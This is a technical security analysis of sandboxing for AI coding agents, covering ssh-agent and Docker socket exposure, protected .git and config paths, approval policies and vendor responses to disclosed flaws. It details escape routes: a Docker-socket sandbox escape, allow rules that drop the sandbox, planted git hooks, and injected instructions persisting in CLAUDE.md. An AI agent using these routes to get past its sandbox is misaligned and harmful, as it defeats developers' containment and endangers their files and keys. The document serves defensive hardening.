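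When git signs with an SSH key, the signing program needs the public key file as well as the socket, and that file was in the blocked folder. Apache Magpie allows access to that one file, which isn't secret, and keeps the rest of the folder blocked.

Another failure involved hardware keys. Apache Magpie has a small program that shows a window when the key needs to be touched. An earlier version stored its working files in a directory the sandbox didn't let it write to, so the window never appeared. The request timed out because nobody touched the key, and the user again got an error that ssh-agent had refused. Apache Magpie moved the files to a directory that sandboxed commands can use. A confirmation step has to work inside the sandbox too, or users will see it as another thing that breaks their commits.

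### What the exception gives back

A developer who lets a sandboxed coding agent connect to ssh-agent to sign commits also lets every command in the sandbox use every key that ssh-agent holds. Unless those keys have limits, an injected instruction can result in a command that signs a commit the developer never saw or requests the signature for a login.

Network rules make it harder for a sandboxed command to log in over SSH. Anthropic reports that on macOS, git can't use SSH from inside the sandbox even when the host is allowed. On Linux it works once the user allows the host, so a command that can also reach ssh-agent could publish code as the user. Blocking SSH connections doesn't fully prevent misuse of ssh-agent on either system, because the agent doesn't need to be on the computer that is logging in. Arch Linux's *ssh agent.1* describes how users can forward ssh-agent access to a remote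 machine and log in from there. A command that can reach ssh-agent and exchange data with an outsider through a permitted website could, in principle, provide a signature for the outsider's own login.

A touch requirement on a hardware device protects only the keys it is turned on for, and a device can hold one key for signing and another for logging in. Apache Magpie's recommended setup leaves touch off for the login key unless git uses that key to sign commits. A command that can reach the login key through gpg-agent may therefore get a login signature without a touch, even though every commit still needs one. Teams that allow access to the gpg-agent socket should probably require touch for both keys.

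A separate key for the coding agent would reduce the risk further. GitHub, for example, lets users register an SSH key for signing only, so it can't be used to log in. The developer can load that key into a second ssh-agent and give the sandbox only that ssh-agent's socket. This is fairly simple on macOS, but on Linux the developer also has to hide the original socket if the sandbox relies on seccomp. Commits signed with this key would show that the coding agent made them, which is more accurate than signing them as the developer.

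Apache Magpie also allows a signed commit to run outside the sandbox with the user's approval, which avoids leaving ssh-agent open to every other command. As with Zed's unsandboxed commits, this is safe only if the coding agent couldn't have changed the git hooks. Unsigned commits avoid both problems if the project accepts them until a person has reviewed the work. The developer can then sign from an ordinary terminal, with the same caution about hooks, and the signature shows that someone has checked the change.

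## The Docker socket

Docker runs programs in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the filesystem and network. It starts from an image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. Developers use containers to run a test database, for example, or to build the image that will later run on a server. The `docker` command sends requests over a Unix socket to the Docker daemon, a background program that creates and manages the containers. The daemon is a local service like ssh-agent, but its clients can request much more than a signature. They can have it start any program and give that program access to any folder on the machine.

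### Why the daemon's authority covers the whole host

The daemon runs as root, the administrator account on Linux, unless the user chooses rootless mode. An ordinary feature lets a client share a directory of the host (the machine the daemon runs on) with a container. Docker explains that this sharing doesn't limit the container's access rights, so a container given the host's entire disk can change anything on it. Docker therefore warns that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon".

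| Step | Process that acts | Whose rights it has | What the kernel checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's shell command connects to Docker's socket | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | May this process connect? That depends on the sandbox. |
| 2 | The command requests a container that includes a host folder | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | Nothing about the folder. The request is data on an open connection. |
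| 3 | The daemon creates the container and attaches the folder | Root's | May root do this? Yes. |
| 4 | A program in the container changes a file in the folder | Those the daemon gave the container | May this process write there? Yes. |

The sandbox's limits don't reach the program in step 4, because the daemon started it.

File permissions on the socket don't help much either. Early versions of Docker listened on a localhost port, which a malicious web page could reach through the developer's browser. Version 0.5.2 switched to a Unix socket, partly so that administrators could restrict access with ordinary file permissions. But an agent's commands run under the developer's own account, so they normally pass this check too. On Linux, developers commonly get access by joining the `docker` group. In *AI-Jail*, akitaonrails (2026), who develops a sandboxing tool for coding agents, advises treating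 membership of that group as administrator rights without a password.

Docker also warns that web servers creating containers for visitors must check each parameter carefully, or a malicious visitor could get them to create arbitrary containers. A coding agent with access to the daemon is in a similar position because it turns text from strangers into requests, but it has no fixed code that checks the parameters.

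### What changes with Docker Desktop on a Mac

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac, Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a Linux virtual machine. Root in that virtual machine isn't root on the Mac, but the virtual machine has a file-sharing channel to the Mac so that containers can use the developer's project files.

NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) describes how an agent in Cursor's sandbox could use the Docker socket to start a container with elevated rights, which could then read and write the user's home directory without an additional permission prompt. This also allowed the agent to run commands on the Mac itself with the user's rights. The record doesn't explain how, but a home directory normally contains files that run when the user logs in or opens a terminal, so an agent that changes one of them through the container can get its commands run outside the sandbox.

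Docker Desktop's virtual machine therefore protects macOS better than it protects the user's files. On a single-user laptop, the SSH keys, cloud credentials and unrelated projects are usually all in the home directory.

The flaw affected Cursor on macOS when the agent ran commands automatically in the sandbox and the machine had both Docker Desktop and the Dev Containers CLI, a tool for setting up development environments in containers. GitHub rated its severity 7.7 out of 10, assuming that an attack requires some condition on the victim's machine and only passive involvement from the user. Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0, which The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates to 2 April. NVD published the record on 11 August.

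### Three vendors' answers to one finding

Pillar Security reported the same finding for Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. According to its *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All*, the replies differ mainly over whether a user who has allowed network access has also accepted the risk from Docker.

Cursor accepted the report, settled on high severity and shipped a fix. Pillar notes that the escape worked only with network access turned on in Cursor, a condition the NVD record omits. The best argument for Cursor's decision is that a developer who turns on network access for an agent probably wants it to download libraries, and has no reason to think commands could also write anywhere in the home directory. The sandbox was supposed to confine writes to the workspace and failed to do so under a supported setting.

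OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and that an agent could be led to write outside the workspace. It paid Pillar for the report but classed it as informational and declined to issue a CVE, partly because the problem depended on the configuration and the machine and didn't affect every session. Those limits do matter for severity, since developers who left the network off or didn't have Docker weren't exposed. But Cursor's users were also exposed only if they had Docker and network access, and Cursor published an advisory. The scoring system already lowers the score of a flaw that needs particular conditions, so these conditions don't seem a good reason to withhold a CVE.

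OpenAI also argued that its current permissions model denies access to Unix sockets, including Docker's, unless the user explicitly allows it. This may not apply to the configuration Pillar tested. Pillar used Codex's older sandbox settings with network access switched on, and its description of the test includes no separate permission for Docker's socket. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents the newer permission profiles, which are in beta and block local services by default. A session uses either the profiles or the older settings, so OpenAI's description can be accurate for the profiles without showing that the older settings are safe.

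The Gemini CLI team replied that the behaviour wasn't a bug because it documents the risks. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* partly supports this. The default macOS profile has "permissive" in its name, and Google states that it allows network access and broad file reads. Users who want tighter limits can choose from five other profiles.

On the same page, Google says the default profile confines writes to the project directory, which isn't true if a command can reach Docker. The closest it comes to a warning is a general note that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks". Developers would recognize the danger from that note only if they already knew how Docker's daemon works. Google mentions Docker's socket only when giving instructions to users who run Gemini CLI inside a container and also want its sandbox. They have to share the host's socket with that container so that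 the CLI can start a second container beside it. Google doesn't add that this gives the first container control of the host's daemon.

### What "fixed" means in each product

Pillar's longer post reports a fix only for Cursor, although the summary table by Cohen and colleagues lists the three products in one row and marks the issue as fixed. The advisory linked in that row is Cursor's. Techzine named all three products and repeated that the problem had been resolved.

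| Product | Published fix | Current documented behaviour | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Version 3.0.0 | The sandbox hides Docker's socket | Whether opening the network also opens the socket |
| Codex CLI | None for this finding | Permission profiles deny sockets by default | Whether the session uses a profile or the older settings |
| Gemini CLI | None | The default macOS profile allows network access | Whether sandboxed commands can reach Docker |

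Cursor's current position on access to the Docker socket isn't fully settled. In the forum thread *Auto-review, sandbox and the Docker*, Cursor said that sandboxed commands can't see Docker's socket or the developer's containers, and that no separate switch gives them access. In another thread, *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands that connect to Docker containers*, a developer complained that the agent couldn't run a project's tests because it couldn't find the database, which ran in a container. The same command worked in an ordinary terminal. Cursor replied that the macOS sandbox blocks Unix sockets and suggested opening the sandbox's network to all destinations, which would also open Docker's socket.

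It is unclear whether that advice predates version 3.0.0. If it still works, a developer who follows it to get tests running restores the access that Pillar reported. A security team can check this harmlessly by turning on network access and having the agent list the running containers from inside the sandbox. If the list appears, the agent can reach the daemon. The same check works for Codex and Gemini CLI.

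Google also offers Gemini CLI users a sandbox that runs in a container and, by default, can access only the project's workspace. The Docker socket is therefore absent unless the user adds it. Users have to turn on any Gemini CLI sandbox themselves, so a company can't assume that its developers have one.

### Sharing the socket by default

The ai-jail tool wraps a coding agent in limits from Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp. Up to version 1.15, it also placed the host's Docker socket inside the sandbox by default whenever the host had one. docs.rs' *ai-jail 1.14.0* lists the socket among the things left open because the default mode "favors usability", and mentions an option to stop sharing it.

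Sharing the Docker socket let an agent in ai-jail start a test database without any setup, but it also undid the tool's other protections. In July 2026, a user called mdindoffer reported that an agent inside the sandbox could get the Docker daemon to read any file on the host as root. ai-jail's file rules couldn't prevent this because the daemon read the files from outside the sandbox.

According to akitaonrails, the report was correct and the default was a design mistake. The README had warned users about the socket, but he concluded that a default this dangerous is a vulnerability even when documented. The Gemini CLI team took roughly the opposite view of its own documentation, which is less specific than ai-jail's was. His position is more convincing, because a developer who never uses containers has no reason to read about Docker's socket but was just as exposed as one who uses them daily.

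### Making access an explicit choice

The fix was ready on the day of the report. Since version 1.16.0, ai-jail leaves the Docker socket out of the sandbox unless the user asks for it. If the user does, ai-jail prints a warning that this amounts to giving the agent root on the host. Its strictest mode never includes the socket.

Docker once offered a similar choice. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) describes how Docker Sandboxes, at launch, ran each agent in a container inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine. Users could mount the host's Docker socket in that container, which let the agent build images, start multi-container applications and manage containers that were already running. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warned that this gave the agent root-level privileges and a possible way out of the sandbox, and advised using the option only when the user fully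 trusted the code the agent was working with.

Making the Docker socket opt-in protects developers who don't need containers, but gives those who do no extra protection while the socket is available. akitaonrails suggests enabling it only in projects where the developer would trust the agent with administrator rights. Few projects meet that standard if the agent also reads bug reports and web pages, and he acknowledges that some of his own projects need the socket.

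Where the tool stores this setting also matters. In version 1.16.0, one line in a project's own settings file could turn the socket on, so a cloned repository could include that line. If the agent could write to the file, a prompt injection might also add the line for the next session. According to *github akitaonrails/ai-jail v1.18.0*, project files can no longer enable such access. They can still tighten the sandbox, but the user has to grant extra access in global settings or on the command line. Any tool with a setting of this kind should keep it outside the workspace.

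### Running Docker commands outside the sandbox

Another policy is to keep the socket out of the sandbox and run Docker commands on the host. In *Auto-review, sandbox and the Docker*, Cursor advises developers whose agents need containers to switch from the sandbox to allowlist mode, where all the agent's commands run on the host and those not on the list need approval. Snowflake's coding agent instead lets users list commands that always run on the host under the normal permission rules, and its example includes Docker. Other commands stay in the sandbox, which is better than giving them all access to the socket.

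How much this helps depends on the permission rules. Cursor says that commands on its allowlist skip the sandbox and run immediately. If a developer puts Docker on that list, the agent can send the daemon any request without a prompt, just as it could with the socket. Approving each Docker command is safer, but the developer must check which folders and rights the command would give the container. A request to start a project's usual set of containers may not show these, because they can be set in a configuration file that the agent has edited.

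Cursor says that an agent that can't detect Docker assumes it isn't installed and uses the tools on the developer's machine instead. Those may be the wrong versions for the project, and the developer then has to fix any resulting problems.

### Filters and rootless daemons

One compromise is to put a filtering proxy between the client and the daemon, which forwards permitted kinds of request and refuses the rest. For ai-jail, mdindoffer proposed a proxy that would let a container share a folder only if the agent could already write to it. The agent could still start a database or build an image, but it couldn't use a container to reach the home directory. akitaonrails is considering this for a later release.

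Complete rules for the proxy are hard to write. They have to cover shared folders, elevated rights, and any request to run a command inside an existing container, which may already have access to more of the host. Someone also has to review them whenever Docker adds a feature. This is a lot of work for one developer, so a company that relies on a proxy should choose a maintained one and start with a short list of permitted requests.

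A rootless daemon runs with the user's rights, so a malicious request can't gain root. Podman, an alternative to Docker, runs rootless by default and has no permanent central daemon, though it can offer a socket that works with Docker clients. Running rootless helps only to a limited extent with a coding agent, because an agent that reaches the daemon can still change the user's SSH folder, as akitaonrails points out. Keeping the agent away from such files was a main purpose of the sandbox.

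Rootless containers can also have slower networking, and some images fail in them because they are built to run as root. Podman's socket works with many Docker tools but causes problems for some, including Testcontainers, a library that starts containers for automated tests. Alternatively, Docker can map root in a container to an ordinary account on the host. It has supported this since version 1.10 but leaves it off by default, and images and stored data that depend on root may stop working.

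### A separate daemon for each agent

Docker Sandboxes no longer use the host's daemon for the agent's containers. Each agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and each microVM has its own Docker Engine, which includes a daemon. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent's Docker commands go to that engine, and the agent cannot reach the host's daemon.

This design doesn't need rules about which requests are dangerous. The agent can ask for a container with access to the entire disk, and the daemon will create it, but the disk belongs to the microVM. If the agent damages the microVM, the developer can delete it and start again.

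Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues against putting the second daemon in a container because the daemon would need elevated privileges, which weaken the container's isolation.

The separate daemon closes only the Docker route, and several others can remain open:

- Tool servers that a user runs locally through Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the microVM. If one of them starts a container, it uses the host's Docker.
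- If the developer shares the project folder directly, the agent can still plant hooks, tasks and build scripts in it.
- Docker forwards the developer's ssh-agent into the microVM by default, so any process inside can request signatures.

The last of these is an odd default for a product meant for untrusted agents. Developers who don't need SSH inside the microVM should turn it off.

### What the separate daemon costs

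Docker's technical documentation, *Architecture*, says that sandboxes use more resources than the alternatives because each needs its own virtual machine and daemon, although Docker's April 2026 post told developers, "There is no tradeoff". Sandboxes also can't share images, so a developer who runs three agents on one project may store the same large image three times. Disk use grows as the agents build images and install packages.

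Speed seems to be a smaller problem. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a developer from the company's community programme timed the same image build at about 105 seconds on the host and 89 in a sandbox, and put the difference down to normal variation. Both builds ignored cached layers, the reusable parts of an image, so the comparison leaves out the delay users are most likely to notice, when a new sandbox has to download and build everything for the first time. Deleting a sandbox also deletes its images.

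The same developer ran into one problem on an Apple silicon Mac. A library in the project expected a different memory page size, so the build reported failure even though it had generated all its output correctly. Finding the cause took half an hour.

Moving to a sandbox also leaves some of the existing setup behind. Docker notes that an agent's personal settings and hooks stay on the host, although project settings remain available. A developer's existing containers also stay on the host, so the agent has to either start its own copy of a test database, which may need test data, or connect to the existing one through a network permission.

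| Policy | What the developer gains | What the developer pays | What a hijacked agent can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socket shared by default | Containers work without setup | The sandbox's protection, in every project on a machine with Docker | The host's daemon |
| Socket shared by choice | Containers work once enabled | A decision for each project, and the sandbox's protection while the socket is shared | The host's daemon while the socket is shared |
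| Separate daemon in a microVM | The agent can build and run containers freely | More memory and disk space, repeated downloads and a second setup | The microVM and whatever the developer shares with it |

The separate daemon is worth running for an agent that has to build images or start containers itself, but many projects don't need it. A test suite that uses a database in a container usually has to connect only to the database, not to Docker. The developer can start the container from an ordinary terminal and let the sandbox reach only that database's port, if the product allows such a narrow exception. A hijacked agent could then damage the test data, but it couldn't use Docker to access the home directory.

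## How Codex CLI protects files and sockets

Codex CLI keeps a few folders read-only and relies on approval for most other risky actions. In workspace-write, its usual mode for editing a project, commands can change files in the workspace and temporary folders, except in three folders that git or coding agents read. A command that needs to write to those three folders must run outside the sandbox, which by default requires the user's approval.

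### The folders that stay read-only

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three protected paths in every folder that the agent may write to:

- `.git`, which holds the repository's history and settings;
- `.agents`, which holds files for coding agents;
- `.codex`, which holds the project's Codex configuration.

The protection covers everything inside them, so a sandboxed command can't add a hook to `.git/hooks` or name a helper program in `.git/config`. Like Zed, Codex locks the whole folder rather than just the files that can start programs, so it also blocks ordinary commits.

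Sometimes, as in a worktree, `.git` is a file that gives the location of the real metadata folder. Codex protects both the file and the folder. If it protected only the file, the agent could change the hooks and settings whenever the folder was in a writable location.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested this protection in Codex 0.171.0 on Linux as part of a study of eight coding agents. The workspace-write sandbox blocked all 8 attempts to change git metadata and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files. Codex's classifier for dangerous commands rated 27 of these 28 commands as safe, so the kernel blocked git changes that the classifier would have allowed. The sandbox does not protect ordinary project files, because the mode exists to let the agent change them. Developers therefore still need a backup or a recent commit in case the agent deletes their work.

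### How the rule grew

Codex's developers protected `.git` on macOS first. *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt*, a mirrored copy of that change, describes a Seatbelt profile that allows writes to the workspace except in its `.git` folder. The developers left pointer files and Linux for later.

| Stage | What became read-only | Where |
|---|---|---|
| First change | A `.git` folder at the top of a writable folder | macOS |
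| A 2025 change for Windows | The same folder | Windows |
| Preparation for project-level configuration | An existing `.codex` folder | macOS |
| Linux mounts | `.git`, the target of a pointer file, and `.codex` | Linux |
| By late April 2026 | `.agents` as well | macOS and Linux |

*Commit graph* (2025) describes the Windows rule as a way to match the macOS sandbox. The developers added `.codex` because Codex was about to start reading configuration from project folders. An agent that could write this configuration might change Codex's behavior in the next session. According to *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, the developers also extended a test to run real commands under Seatbelt and check that they could not change the Codex configuration or a git hook.

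Linux needed a different method because Landlock can't exclude one folder from a writable workspace. *linux sandbox*, a technical note from Codex's source code, explains that Codex first used mounts to make the protected folders read-only, then applied Landlock. A mount can make an existing folder available with tighter permissions than it normally has. The kernel allows a write only if both mechanisms permit it, so the read-only mount blocks changes even where Landlock would allow them.

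Codex later added Bubblewrap as an option, then made it the default in version 0.115. Bubblewrap makes the disk read-only, reopens the workspace for writing, and then makes the protected folders read-only again. A company that still runs old versions should check the operating system as well as the version number, since the same release could protect a Mac and leave a Linux machine exposed.

The original rule covered only a `.git` folder directly inside a writable folder. If the user started Codex one level higher, in a folder that contained several projects, each project's `.git` stayed writable. The developers intended this and wrote a test for it. In a comment in the test, they explain that users who start Codex outside a repository have already accepted a risk, because git can't back up their work there. But users who accept that the agent might lose some work haven't necessarily accepted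 that git might later run a program the agent planted.

OpenAI's current description still mentions only `.git` at the top of each writable folder. Developers can protect the repository they want Codex to change by starting Codex inside it, but this doesn't protect a second repository deeper in the project, or one under another name like the kind that got past Cursor's first fix.

### Protecting a folder that does not exist yet

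A new project may have no `.git` or `.codex` folder. If the sandbox protects only existing folders, the agent can create the missing one and fill it with settings that git or Codex will later read.

Seatbelt handles this easily because its rules can block a path whether or not anything exists there. Bubblewrap needs an existing path to attach its read-only layer to. If the folder is missing, Bubblewrap creates an empty placeholder, which also appears in the developer's real project.

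One version of *linux sandbox* describes Codex using this method for every missing protected path. The method caused problems with git, because an empty placeholder named `.git` can change which repository git finds, including for programs outside the sandbox.

In April 2026, Bolin (2026), in *Commit Graph*, a mirrored log of changes to Codex, explained a compromise.

| Missing folder | macOS | Linux |
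|---|---|---|
| `.git` | Codex blocks its creation | Codex lets commands create it |
| `.agents` | Codex blocks its creation | Codex lets commands create it |
| `.codex` | Codex blocks its creation | Codex blocks its creation and can ask the user |

A placeholder for `.agents` wouldn't interfere with git, but it would leave an unexpected item in the project, so Codex also skips it on Linux. Bolin kept the protection for a missing `.codex` so that an agent would need approval to create a project's first Codex configuration. This is reasonable if Codex can protect only one of them without breaking git, because a newly created `.codex` folder could affect Codex itself.

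Because of the exception for `.git`, an agent on Linux can create a repository in a folder that lacks one, choose its settings, and wait for the developer's editor to run git with those settings. Codex reduces this risk by recommending read-only mode by default for folders without version control. A user who chooses workspace-write anyway could create the repository first, so that `.git` already exists and Codex can make it read-only without a placeholder.

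Codex has a similar problem with files that commands aren't allowed to read. A permission profile, the newer way to set Codex's limits, can hide all files that match a pattern, such as those that usually contain passwords. On macOS, Seatbelt applies the pattern directly. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files before the sandbox starts and hides the ones it finds. A matching file that appears while a command is running would presumably stay readable. If the search fails, Codex refuses to start the sandbox rather than run the command with some of the files exposed.

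### Folders that Codex leaves writable

Unlike Cursor, Codex doesn't protect `.vscode` or `.claude` by default, so its agent can write tasks and hooks for other products. Build scripts and tests are also writable. OpenAI warns that other tools or users may later run such files outside the sandbox.

A permission profile can make more folders read-only. OpenAI's example does this for `.devcontainer`, which contains instructions for building a development environment. A team could do the same for its editor's task files and the hook files of any other agent it uses. These restrictions interfere little with an agent's work, because it seldom needs to change those files.

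OpenAI recommends building a custom profile on the built-in workspace profile so that the standard protections carry over. Several examples on the same page define a profile from scratch, and OpenAI doesn't state whether `.git` stays read-only in them. A team that copies one of these examples should check whether `.git` is still protected before relying on it.

### What happens when the agent commits

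A commit can't succeed inside Codex's sandbox because it has to write to `.git`, which the sandbox blocks. If the agent tries anyway, this is the usual sequence:

| Step | Process that acts | Whose rights it has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Git, started by the agent's command | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | The kernel refuses the write to `.git` |
| 2 | Codex | The developer's, in full | Codex asks to run the command outside the sandbox |
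| 3 | Git, after the user approves | The developer's, in full | Git creates the commit and runs any hooks for it |
| 4 | Programs that the hooks start | The developer's, in full | They can change anything the developer can |

As with a commit approved in Zed, the hooks run with full rights, but the agent couldn't have changed those in `.git/hooks` beforehand.

Some teams, however, share their hooks through an ordinary project folder, which the agent can write to. Even a hook inside `.git` often runs the project's tests or a formatter with settings from the workspace. If the developer approves a commit, code the agent has just written may therefore run without a sandbox. It is safer to review the hooks and whatever they call before approving the commit, or to commit with hooks turned off and run the checks inside the sandbox.

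Codex's approval policy determines who decides on step 3.

| Approval policy | What happens to a commit |
|---|---|
| Untrusted | Codex asks before any command outside a small trusted set |
| On-request | Codex asks when the command has to leave the sandbox |
| On-request with automatic review | A second agent decides |
| Never | Codex doesn't ask, so the sandbox keeps blocking the commit |

The last policy is fairly safe in workspace-write mode, since commands stay in the sandbox and the developer can commit afterwards. It becomes dangerous when the user also removes the sandbox. Codex has a single option that sets this policy and removes the sandbox, and OpenAI advises against using it.

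With automatic review, a second agent checks only actions that already need approval. It looks for attempts to send data out, find credentials, permanently weaken security or destroy something. OpenAI's policy refuses critical-risk actions and requires enough user authorization for high-risk ones. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. But an ordinary commit will probably look harmless to the reviewer, even if its hook calls a dangerous script. A team that uses automatic review should keep its hooks where the agent can't write.

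The prompts can also push developers towards weaker settings. In the forum post *Safer local Git autonomy for sandboxed Codex without broad .git write access*, a Codex user complains that local git work leads to manual commits, repeated approvals or broader permissions than they wanted. The user built a small tool server that lets Codex check status, read short summaries of changes, prepare branches and commit named files, but not contact remote repositories. Delegating to a service that accepts only a short list of requests is better than making `.git` writable. Anyone who adopts such a server should still check whether its commits run hooks, because the server runs outside the sandbox.

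### How an allow rule removes the sandbox

Users can write rules that let Codex run certain commands without asking. Li found that when every part of a command matches an allow rule, Codex also runs it outside the sandbox, even if the user selected read-only mode.

Li tested this with 55 commands that used ordinary inspection tools to write files or start other programs. Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting changes to files for all 55. Under rules that allowed the inspection tools, 39 would have run without the sandbox. Li then ran Codex with two language models in ten live trials, and all ten produced the forbidden effect with no sandbox running.

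Codex's rules match the beginning of a command, so a rule that allows a tool for reading files may also let it write them, since many tools that normally read can write when given another argument. A user who allows such a tool probably doesn't expect this. Cohen and colleagues found an earlier example in Codex, whose built-in list trusted a git command by name although its options could write files. OpenAI's documentation now lists git options that redirect output or override settings as needing approval under the untrusted policy.

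In workspace-write mode, allow rules for inspection tools help little because Codex already runs sandboxed commands without asking. Teams should keep allow rules for specific commands that have to leave the sandbox, and treat each rule as a standing approval to run that command with the developer's full rights. OpenAI could remove the problem by letting an allow rule skip the prompt without turning off the sandbox.

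### Codex's own call to git

Li also found that Codex 0.171.0 ran git outside the sandbox at start-up, before the model had acted, and that git then ran a program named by a setting in an untrusted repository. Li reported the flaw to OpenAI on 22 November 2026 and withheld the details to give OpenAI time to fix it, so it is safest to assume the flaw remains open until OpenAI announces a fix.

This is the same kind of flaw as GitSpawn. Neither read-only mode nor Codex's existing protection against hostile git hooks stopped it. Li blocked the attack by preventing the start-up call from using the project's own repository settings. Users can reduce the risk by getting unfamiliar projects through an ordinary clone, as with GitSpawn, or by opening them first in a disposable virtual machine.

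### Unix sockets and network access

Codex keeps network access off by default in workspace-write mode. A user who turns on network access can also turn on a filtering proxy through a separate setting.

| Network access for commands | Filtering proxy | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | No network destinations |
| On | Off | Any destination, directly |
| On | On | Only permitted destinations, and none at first |

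A user can easily end up with the middle row's setup by accident, by turning on the network to download a library without also turning on the proxy. OpenAI describes the list of permitted Unix sockets as part of the proxy's settings. When the proxy is running, commands can't reach a socket until the user allows its path. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to sockets when the network is on and the proxy is off, which is close to the setup in which Pillar Security reached Docker. Defenders should avoid that combination unless they have tested it.

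Turning on the network in a permission profile doesn't start the proxy by itself, and OpenAI recommends that most profiles that do this also list permitted domains.

Allowing a socket by path limits which service a command can contact but not what the command can ask that service to do. This matters most for ssh-agent and Docker. OpenAI calls socket access a local escape hatch and advises using it sparingly. Codex also has a setting that permits all sockets. Its name begins with "dangerously", and it is dangerous to use on a developer's machine.

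The proxy blocks localhost and private network addresses unless the user names the exact address or turns on wider local access. A rule that permits every public site doesn't open localhost, and a public-looking hostname that resolves to a local address stays blocked. However, Codex removes simple port numbers from its host rules, so a rule meant for a test database on localhost appears to open the other local ports too. A project whose tests need one database may be better off with a separate virtual machine that contains only that database.

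An attacker can try to get around the address check through DNS rebinding, which makes a website's name point to a public address during the check and to a local address immediately afterwards. Codex looks up each name before allowing the connection and blocks names whose lookup fails, but OpenAI acknowledges that this only reduces the risk. To prevent the attack completely, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it checked. Companies that expect such attacks also need a firewall outside Codex.

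Codex's permission profiles cover the shell commands it runs, while tool servers and connected apps have their own controls. Codex always asks the user before making a tool call that the tool's maker has labelled destructive. This protects users from mistakes with correctly labelled tools, but a malicious or careless maker can leave the label off.

Codex includes a test command that runs any program in its sandbox. A security team can use it to try harmless requests, such as asking ssh-agent to list its keys or Docker to list its containers, under the same settings its developers use. On macOS, the command can also record what the sandbox blocked. Running the command is a better check than reading the configuration, particularly for companies that still use the older sandbox settings.

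### What an administrator can enforce

A company can put requirements in a managed file that users' own settings can't loosen. They can cover several of the controls described above:

- which sandbox modes or permission profiles users may choose;
- who may review approvals, and which policy an automatic reviewer follows;
- which network destinations commands may reach;
- whether web search uses live pages or OpenAI's stored copies.

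The first is the most useful, because it can rule out the mode without a sandbox. OpenAI's *running codex safely* reports that the company allows its own staff only the read-only and workspace-write modes. The company's network policy permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

OpenAI's example also makes the folder where developers keep their projects writable, so they don't have to add each project by hand. Codex protects `.git` only at the top of a writable folder, so it could change the Git metadata of other projects in that folder. A company that copies the example should test whether Codex can write to a second project's `.git`, or add projects one at a time.

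When an administrator sets a list of permitted profiles, Codex refuses every profile not on it, including built-in ones and any that OpenAI adds later. New releases therefore can't introduce a looser option without the administrator's consent. The list also makes Codex use permission profiles instead of the older settings, which the administrator should remove first. However, OpenAI suggests keeping the older restriction on sandbox modes until every machine runs version 0.138.0 or later.

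Administrators should also check that the sandbox can start. Codex generally refuses to run a command when the operating system can't enforce the chosen profile. Inside a Docker container, Bubblewrap may lack the rights it needs, and OpenAI then suggests turning off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. Doing so makes the protected paths writable, which is a risk if the container shares the project folder with the developer's machine. OpenAI's example container includes Bubblewrap so that Codex can keep its sandbox where the container permits it, and companies should prefer that setup when they can.

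## How Claude Code protects files and sockets

Unlike Codex, which locks whole folders, Claude Code protects individual files. Its sandbox blocks changes to git's hooks and settings but leaves the rest of `.git` writable, so the agent can usually commit and run any hooks inside the sandbox. These protections apply only to shell commands, and only when the user has turned the sandbox on.

### What runs outside the sandbox

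Anthropic lists several parts of Claude Code that the sandbox does not limit.

| Part of Claude Code | Does the sandbox limit it? | What else controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Yes | Permission rules |
| Built-in tools for files and web pages | No | Permission rules |
| Local tool servers | No | Permission rules cover the model's calls, but the server has the user's full access |
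| Agent hooks | No | Nothing while they run |
| Language servers and helper commands, such as the one that fills the status line | No | Nothing while they run |

Some sandbox settings therefore don't apply to Claude Code's built-in tools. Hiding a file from sandboxed commands doesn't stop the reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't restrict the web tool. A permission rule that denies edits to a file applies to both the editing tool and shell commands, because Claude Code adds the paths in permission rules to the sandbox's configuration. The University of Vermont recommends a permission rule for any path that Claude should never access.

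Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox on Windows outside WSL2, where the sandbox doesn't work. If a required package is missing on Linux, it shows a warning by default and runs commands unsandboxed.

### Handoffs through the editing tool

When the model uses the editing tool, Claude Code's own process writes the file with the developer's full rights. The kernel applies no sandbox rules to that process, so the only check is Claude Code's decision whether to allow the write.

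| What the agent changes | With the editing tool | With a sandboxed shell command |
|---|---|---|
| A test or build script | Claude Code asks first in Manual mode, but not in the mode that accepts edits | The kernel allows the write |
| A git hook or an agent settings file | The permission system decides | The kernel refuses the write |
| A file outside the workspace | The permission system decides | The kernel refuses the write unless the user has opened that folder |

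In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, the agent can change files with shell commands without a prompt, even when the developer is in Manual mode. The developer may not realize this, because other edits still trigger prompts. The sandbox's other mode, regular permissions, restores the prompts for shell commands.

The permission system has its own protected paths for hooks and settings, separate from the sandbox's list. When it prompts the user, a hasty approval may let the editing tool write to a file that the kernel would have blocked a shell command from changing. A deny rule is safer for files the agent never needs to change.

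Claude Code itself can run a file that the agent has changed. Suppose a team's agent hook calls a formatting script in an ordinary project folder. The sandbox protects the settings that define the hook but not the script, so the agent could change the script and Claude Code would later run it with full rights. Keeping such scripts in `.claude/hooks`, which the sandbox protects, prevents shell commands from changing them.

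Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, warns that malicious text written to a file can later be read by the model itself. Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions from `CLAUDE.md` when it starts, so injected text saved in that file returns in every session. The sandbox's published list of protected paths doesn't include a project's `CLAUDE.md`. The sandbox would still confine any shell command the injected text led Claude to run, but it doesn't confine the editing tool.

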